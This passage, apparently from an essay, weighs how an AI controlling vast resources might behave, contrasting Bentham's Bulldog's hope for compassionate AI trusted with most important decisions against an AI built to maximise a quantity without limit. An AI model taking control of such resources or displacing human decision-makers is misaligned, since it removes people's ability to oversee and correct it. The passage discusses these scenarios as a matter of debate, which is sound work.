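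An AI controller might not have human-like personal wants. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that designers could make AI systems more compassionate and scrupulous than evolution made people, and would trust them with most important decisions after thorough testing. An AI that wanted to find out what was good would have a reason to reflect before using the galaxies. But an AI designed to increase some quantity without limit would have no personal share to satisfy first and nothing left over to leave undecided.
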